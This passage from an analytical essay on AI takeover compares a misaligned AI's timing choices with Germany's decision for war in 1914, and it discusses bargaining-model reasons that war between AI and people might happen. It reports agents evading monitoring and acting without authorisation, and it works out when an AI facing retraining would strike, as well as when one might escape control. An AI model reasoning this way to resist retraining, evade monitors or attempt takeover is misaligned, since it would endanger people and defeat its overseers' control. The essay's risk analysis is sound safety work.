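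That pessimism came partly from the scenario, in which the AI had already spread worldwide. Each exercise also lasted only two hours, and nobody had to prepare for it. But the week allowed for attribution was realistic. The real investigation in July took nine days from the start of the attack, even with both companies cooperating.

RAND has also studied what might still be tried after an AI had spread that far. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examined three measures that the United States might in theory take alone and at short notice. One was to explode nuclear weapons high above the ground so that the electromagnetic pulse damaged the computers and power systems the AI depended on. A single explosion would do heavy damage over about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering a tenth of the world's land, some 15 million square kilometres,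 would take about 150.

Nobody knows how much damage the electromagnetic pulses from nuclear explosions would do to an AI's data centres. A windowless building with metal walls cuts the strength of a pulse tenfold, and large data centres may be well shielded. The explosions might do more harm to the people fighting the AI than to the AI itself, and other nuclear powers might mistake them for the start of an attack and retaliate.

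The second option was to shut down the internet. A complete shutdown is unlikely because the internet has many alternative routes, and even a partial one would severely disrupt services that people depend on. The third was to release another AI to hunt the first, but such a program does not exist, might fail against a sophisticated opponent and might also escape control. Vermeer concluded that existing tools were unlikely to be reliable and that prevention mattered most.

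He deliberately left out local measures such as cutting power to particular data centres. These would be far easier to use before the AI had spread, when a company might need only to switch off its own machines. People who respond early therefore have more time and much less to do. OpenAI could have stopped one test on 27 June, but by late July it was shutting down a whole family of models and rebuilding parts of its research systems.

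### If nothing shows until the end

An AI might give no visible sign until it had already won, in which case responding faster would not help. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports that the 2026 International AI Safety Report judged that AI systems at the time could not cause humanity to lose control. To do so, they would have to become much better at long-term planning, hiding their actions, evading oversight and resisting shutdown.

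The agents of 2026 left messages where staff could find them, overloaded a service until it failed and set off alarms, yet much of what they did went unnoticed at the time. OpenAI has since told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity linked to its agents, and many of those organisations had presumably seen nothing wrong. In October, the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research reported a flaw in OpenAI's internal systems that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI said it had patched all the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not checked the repairs. Some concealment therefore seems possible already, though hiding hundreds of actions on a company's computers is much easier than hiding the factories and human helpers that a takeover might need.

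A warning that nobody acts on helps an attacker almost as much as no warning. In *AI 2027*, about two months pass between the leaked memo and the point of no return, and a shutdown system is ready, but the people in charge do not decide to use it. A rule agreed beforehand that required a shutdown on that kind of evidence might have saved them, but better monitoring would not have.

If an attack really is invisible, people can rely only on defences that are working before it starts. Examples include manual backups for water and power systems, and Buterin's air filters, which would remove some viruses from a room whether or not anyone knew of an outbreak. Such defences can also force an attacker to act more visibly. In 1914, avoiding the French border forts meant marching through Belgium, which took weeks and which everyone could see.

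## Whether an AI would wait or gamble

People's chances of stopping a takeover depend partly on when the AI attempts it. If it waits until it is almost sure to win, people may be able to do little to stop it, but if it gambles early, it may well fail. Germany's leaders faced a similar choice in 1914. Historians disagree about whether those leaders misjudged their chances or knew they were gambling, and the answer affects what we can learn about AI from the German case.

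### What German leaders expected

The older explanation is overconfidence. In *The Cult of the Offensive*, Van Evera (1984) argues that soldiers across Europe ignored recent wars, which had shown how hard it was to attack men armed with modern rifles and machine guns. Ferdinand Foch, later the supreme Allied commander, claimed that better guns helped the attacker. He reasoned that if 2,000 men attack 1,000 and everyone fires once a minute, the attackers fire 1,000 more bullets a minute than the defenders. If everyone fires ten times a minute, the difference grows to 10,000. The arithmetic is correct, but it ignores that the defenders are shooting from cover at men in the open.

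Jack Snyder, another political scientist, blamed the general staffs. He argued that biases built into military organisations led them to choose offensive strategies even when their country only wanted to defend itself. A related idea is the short-war illusion, the belief that the war would be over in months. In *Imagined War*, Morgan-Owen (2025) credits the historian Lancelot Farrar with popularising the concept.

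Documents support all this. The German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, spoke of a "brief storm". The Kaiser told departing troops in August 1914 that they would be home before the leaves fell. The Bavarian ambassador in Berlin reported that the General Staff expected to defeat France within four weeks, and one general thought two weeks would be enough.

A speech to departing soldiers is poor evidence of what the Kaiser believed. The ambassador's report is better evidence, because he was not trying to encourage troops, but it concerned only the campaign in France. A German officer could expect to beat France in a month and still expect a long war against Russia and Britain.

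Later historians, including Stig Förster and Holger Herwig, found that many German leaders were much gloomier. In 1890 the elder Moltke, the victor of 1870, told the German parliament that the next war might last seven years or even thirty. In about 1905 his nephew, the younger Moltke, who later lost at the Marne, warned the Kaiser that a war with France would be a long struggle that would exhaust Germany even if it won. At the end of July 1914 he wrote to the chancellor that the coming war would ruin the civilisation of almost all Europe for decades. 1914-1918-Online's *Armaments and War Planning in Their Political Dimensions* concludes that he came to expect a long war with or without the Schlieffen Plan. That expectation would also help explain why he decided to spare the Netherlands, since Germany would have had little need of neutral Dutch ports if it expected to win in weeks.

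Morgan-Owen thinks the generals planned for a quick victory because they feared they would lose a long war. Förster adds that officers owed their high position in German society to the claim that they could win wars, which gave them a reason to take the risk. If he is right, their plan was more a gamble with the country to protect their own position than a misreading of the odds.

The political scientist Keir Lieber went furthest, arguing in *The New History of World War I* (2007) that Germany went to war with "eyes wide open", seeking to dominate Europe and knowing that the war would almost certainly be long and bloody. He also denies that its leaders had a bold blueprint for quick victory in the Schlieffen Plan.

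Terence Zuber argued that Schlieffen's 1905 memorandum was a case for a larger army, since it relied on divisions that Germany did not have. In his account, officers who wrote about the war after 1918 invented a perfect plan so that they could blame Moltke, who had died in 1916, for spoiling it. Bombing destroyed much of the German army's archive in 1945, which made the claim hard to check, but other historians answered it with surviving summaries of the yearly deployment plans, which show a strong right wing meant to march through Belgium. Zuber was right that Schlieffen lacked the troops, but Moltke still sent most of the army through Belgium in 1914, so the dispute does little to settle how he rated his chances.

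Snyder replied to Lieber in *Defensive Realism and the "New" History of World War I* (Snyder and Lieber 2008), an exchange of letters. Defensive realism is the theory that states mostly want security and seldom gain it by conquest. On this theory, a state that attacks has usually misjudged something, and many defensive realists treat Germany in 1914 as the leading example. If Germany wanted to rule Europe and accepted the losses war would bring, they can no longer use that example. But Snyder's own explanation is consistent with pessimistic generals, because a staff can doubt its plan and still have no other. Moltke's staff had dropped its alternative plan, a deployment in the east, the year before the war.

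The evidence that Moltke knew he was gambling is stronger than the evidence that the others did. Schlieffen seems to have thought that France would fall in weeks, and some of the officers around Moltke were probably as confident as the ambassador reported. A government can go to war while some of its members expect an easy victory and others expect a disaster that they think will only get worse if they wait.

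### The fear of Russia

The pessimists thought waiting would be worse because Russia was getting stronger. Its army programme of 1913–14 was due to enlarge the peacetime army by 40% and the officer corps by 29% over four years, and new railways in Poland would bring troops to the German border faster. German officials expected that by about 1917 Russia would be too strong to defeat. Bethmann Hollweg wondered whether to plant trees on his estate near Berlin, because he expected the Russians to be there in a few years.

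On 18 July 1914 the German foreign secretary, Gottlieb von Jagow, wrote to one of his ambassadors that Russia would be ready to fight in a few years and would then crush Germany by force of numbers. He did not want a preventive war, but he thought Germany should not avoid a conflict if one came. Jagow later recalled that Moltke had gone further in May and asked him to provoke a war soon, while Germany could still win. Jagow's letter is better evidence than this recollection, which he wrote down after the war, when Moltke was dead and Jagow had a reason to blame him. Bethmann Hollweg admitted during the war that Germany had fought it as a preventive war "in a certain sense".

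The German army, unlike the navy, was in a closing window, a situation in which an actor expects its chance of winning to shrink and so is tempted to strike early. At a meeting between the Kaiser and his commanders, Moltke called war inevitable and added "the sooner, the better", according to German History in Documents and Images' *The War Council (December 1912)*. Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz said at the same meeting that the navy would prefer to wait a year and a half, according to The Local's *Wilhelm II lays plans for war against France, England, Russia* (2014). He was still having the Kiel Canal widened for his largest battleships. Both men could have judged their own position correctly and still disagreed about when to fight.

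Germany may therefore have made either of two errors. Suppose an army has a 30% chance of winning. One general may attack because he wrongly thinks the chance is 80%. Another knows it is 30%, but he is sure that war is coming and expects the chance to fall to 10% in three years. He does better to attack now, even though he will probably lose. Superior intelligence should correct the first general's mistake, but it would not change the second general's decision, which follows from his beliefs.

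But he might be wrong about the future, and a better planner would check. Van Evera argues that the cult of the offensive caused the fear of Russia. In a war that favoured defenders, a larger Russian army would have had great difficulty conquering Germany, so its growth would have been much less alarming. Alfred von Kiderlen-Wächter, Jagow's predecessor, said in 1910 that nobody would start a war unless Germany did. If he was right, the army could have let the window close, because Germany would not have had to fight later.

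### When waiting is dangerous

Many people who fear a takeover expect a misaligned AI to wait until it is certain of victory, as Agent-5 does in *AI 2027* and Sable does in Yudkowsky and Soares's story. An AI does not grow old, and people are likely to give it more to control each year, so hurrying seems foolish if it would lose everything in a failed attempt.

Critics reply that people often start wars when they would have done better to wait. This is a weak answer on its own, because the AI is supposed to plan better than people do. A stronger answer is that a particular AI may soon lose its chance, even as AI as a whole grows more powerful. Its makers may retrain it and change its goals, or replace it with a newer model. Another company may build a stronger AI with different goals.

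An AI like this can strike today, wait and strike later, or comply with its makers. Suppose it values a successful takeover at 1 and a failed one at 0, and expects to get *b* by complying. Its chance of success is *p* today and *q* later, and *s* is its chance of surviving until then with its goals unchanged. If it values being retrained or replaced at 0, waiting is worth *s* × *q*. It should strike today if *p* is greater than both *b* and *s* × *q*.

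Suppose the AI has a 0.2 chance of taking over if it strikes today and a 0.9 chance if it strikes later. If its chance of surviving unchanged until then is 0.1, waiting is worth 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. Striking today is then its better option as long as complying is worth less than 0.2, even though it knows four attempts in five would fail. If its chance of surviving unchanged is 0.5, waiting is worth 0.45, so it should wait. Waiting becomes better than striking today when the chance of survival exceeds about 0.22 (0.2 divided by 0.9).

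The danger may be spread over many months. If the AI has a 10% chance each month of being caught or retrained, it has about a 23% chance of lasting 14 months and a 21% chance of lasting 15. It should therefore wait up to 14 months for the 0.9 chance, but not 15.

The same reasoning suggests that few AIs would wait until they were certain of success. With that monthly risk, waiting another month is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of success by more than a ninth of its current value. An AI that already has a 0.9 chance can't gain that much, because a ninth more would take it to 1. Even a very patient AI would therefore strike once its chance of failing fell to one in ten. It would wait for near certainty only if waiting carried almost no risk, as is the case for Agent-5 once officials trust it.

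The AI's choice depends heavily on whether it minds being retrained. The rule values that outcome at 0, but a successor might share some of the AI's goals. If the AI in the first example valued being replaced at 0.15, waiting would be worth 0.09 + 0.9 × 0.15, or 0.225, and it would no longer strike. An AI that cared only about finishing its current task might not mind being retrained at all. Agent-4 in *AI 2027* avoids being replaced by an AI with other goals by designing a successor that serves its own, but first it has to survive the committee's vote. An AI that rated its chances lower might strike before the vote.

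A stronger rival has less effect on whether an AI waits or gambles if the two can make a deal, as the American and Chinese AIs do in *AI 2027*. Germany could not make such a deal with Russia.

Payne's simulated nuclear crises offer a little evidence about real models. GPT-5.2 was more aggressive in games with a deadline, as one would expect of a player whose opportunity was running out, though the deadline may not have been the cause.

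An AI's fear of being replaced would have a firmer basis than Germany's fear of Russia did. No Russian government had announced a date for invading, and Germany's *b* was high because peace was worth a good deal to it. AI companies openly plan to replace their models, so the main uncertainty is whether an AI would care about being replaced.

### Why two enemies might not make a deal

An AI and its makers might both do better by settling their differences than by fighting. James Fearon made the general argument in 1995, in what is now called the bargaining model of war. War is destructive, so there should always be some peaceful division that both sides prefer to fighting. The puzzle is why they sometimes fail to agree on one.

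Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* applies the model to AI. Two sides, A and B, want to divide something worth 1. If they fight, A wins with probability *p*, and the war destroys a fraction *d* of the total. War is worth *p*(1 − *d*) to A and (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*) to B. If each side is equally likely to win and war would destroy a fifth of the total, war is worth 0.4 to each. A should then accept any share of at least 0.4, and B should let A have up to 0.6. Any division between those limits is better for both than war, and the gap between them equals what the war would destroy.

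Goldstein, a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong, considers AIs that have human-level abilities, can reason about strategy and have goals that conflict with humanity's. He thinks three things could stop them from reaching a deal with people.

The first is an information failure, in which the two sides disagree about who would win. Suppose war would destroy a fifth of the total, and A puts its own chance of winning at 0.7 while B puts A's chance at 0.4. A will then demand at least 0.56 of the total (0.8 × 0.7) and B at least 0.48 (0.8 × 0.6), which adds up to 1.04, more than there is to divide. The same happens whenever A's estimate of its own chance is more than 0.25 above B's estimate of it.

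Goldstein expects such differences to be common between people and AIs. Nobody can convert a score on a multiple-choice test into a chance of winning a war, and there have been no earlier wars of this kind to learn from. Each side might also bluff. Many people may not believe an AI can be an opponent at all, and so would see no need to bargain with it.

He contrasts this with wars between states, where enemies often know each other from earlier fighting. The contrast is weaker than he suggests. France and Germany had fought in 1870 and had studied each other ever since, yet at least one of them was badly wrong in 1914. A contributor to H-Diplo/ISSF, a forum for diplomatic historians, remarks that scholars still disagree about the First World War after a century, so it is not surprising that its leaders failed to understand one another.

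The second obstacle is a power shift, which can cause a war even when both sides know the odds. Suppose people and an AI have to divide something worth 1 this year and again next year. A war now would destroy a fifth of it each year, and the winner would keep the rest. People have a 0.9 chance of winning now but will have only a 0.1 chance next year. If they fight now, they expect 0.9 × 0.8 each year, or 1.44 in all. If they keep the peace, the AI will be able to demand at least 0.72 next year, leaving them at most 0.28. Even if the AI gives them everything this year, they get no more than 1.28, so they do better by fighting now.

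The AI would promise to ask for less next year, but people have no reason to believe it, because nothing will hold it to the promise once it is stronger. A smaller shift in power need not lead to war. If people's chance of winning fell only to 0.5, they could expect up to 1.6 from peace, which is more than they would get by fighting. Goldstein cites Fearon's later argument that rational opponents can often bargain their way through gradual shifts in power, but fears that AI will improve in sudden jumps. Some agreements would also shift power. Accepting an off switch would weaken an AI in every later negotiation, and letting it improve itself would weaken people.

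In this example, humanity is in Germany's position in 1914, watching a rival grow stronger. An AI that expects its makers to act on their fear of it has a reason to strike first. An AI that expects to be replaced also has limited time to act, so both sides may feel that waiting will weaken their position.

People can switch the AI off while it is weak, and they would lose much less by doing so than by fighting a war. The bargaining model describes a later stage, when the AI could fight back. A misaligned AI would try to reach that stage unnoticed, and people would have no reason to bargain until they noticed.

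Goldstein's third obstacle mainly affects how far a war spreads. The economist Thomas Schelling observed that enemies often limit a war without any formal agreement by stopping at an obvious line, which he called a focal point, such as a coast or the use of nuclear weapons. In Goldstein's example, each side gets 0.4 if both limit the war and 0.1 if neither does. If only one side limits it, that side gets nothing and the other gets 0.3. Each side should therefore limit the war only if it thinks the other is more than 50% likely to do the same. The usual lines may not work with an AI, because it may have no cities or civilians that humans could spare in return for it sparing theirs. Its data centres may also stand in the middle of human cities.

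Goldstein suggests making war less likely by measuring AI abilities better, limiting how fast they grow, and giving AIs legal rights, opportunities to trade or even territory such as Antarctica. Rights and trade would raise *b*, the value of complying. In the earlier example, raising *b* to 0.3 would stop the AI that would otherwise gamble on a 0.2 chance, but not the patient AI, for which waiting is worth 0.45. Rights and trade might even help the patient AI, which could save its earnings to improve its later chance of success.

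Goldstein limits the model to AIs whose power is roughly comparable with humanity's, since a much stronger AI would have little reason to bargain. If an AI had a 99.9% chance of winning and the war would destroy only 0.1% of what was at stake, it could expect to gain about 99.8% by fighting. A deal that both sides preferred to war would still be possible in theory, but it would leave people with at most about 0.2%. The model is therefore of little use for analyzing the superintelligence in most forecasts of fast takeover. It is more useful for the weaker AIs that may come first, which are the most likely to gamble and fail.

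### If the gamble fails

A failed takeover attempt could be the clearest warning people ever get. Until then they would have had only arguments about what AIs want, and governments that had refused to restrict AI might change their minds after an actual attack. Some sceptics of a sudden takeover expect an AI of middling ability to try something foolish, and think people will then stop or slow down before anyone builds a more dangerous one.

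How much this helps depends on how people respond to a failed takeover attempt. Suppose five AIs in turn each gamble on a takeover with a 20% chance of success. If people carry on as before after each failure, the chance that one of the five succeeds is about 67%. If each failure leads them to take precautions that halve the next AI's chance, the total is about 34%. If they stop building such systems after the first failure, the total is 20%. That is still a very large risk, and even a failed attack might kill many people.

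People might also fail to recognise a takeover attempt. A misaligned AI that tried early and failed could leave a record much like that of the Hugging Face attack, which grew out of a test. The AI's developers might then fix the security flaw and continue training. Later AIs could also learn from the failure, since reports of it would probably end up in their training data.

Those who expect the worst also reply that even if people learn a great deal from defeating a weak AI, when they build the first one that could reliably beat them, they still won't have tested their methods on anything like it. This is a fair point about the strongest AIs, but it doesn't show that weaker ones would give no warning, or that people would go on to build the stronger ones after being warned.

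By the rule above, if an AI has a real chance of winning and does nothing, its inaction is reassuring only if it had a reason to hurry. A misaligned AI that expected its makers to retrain it next week, and had a 20% chance of escaping their control, would probably have tried to escape. An AI that expected to stay in use for years would behave well whether or not it was misaligned, so its inaction would not support the view of some critics that an AI that passes up a real chance of winning is probably harmless.

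The timing of retraining therefore matters to AI companies. Retraining a suspect model soon gives it less time to grow stronger, but if the model can predict the retraining, it has less to lose by attacking at once. If an attack has a one in a thousand chance of success, the company can accept that risk, and a failed attempt would reveal the problem. If the chance is one in five, announcing the retraining in advance could provoke the attack. The company would need to know which case it was in, and Goldstein's point that an AI's abilities are hard to measure applies to its makers too.
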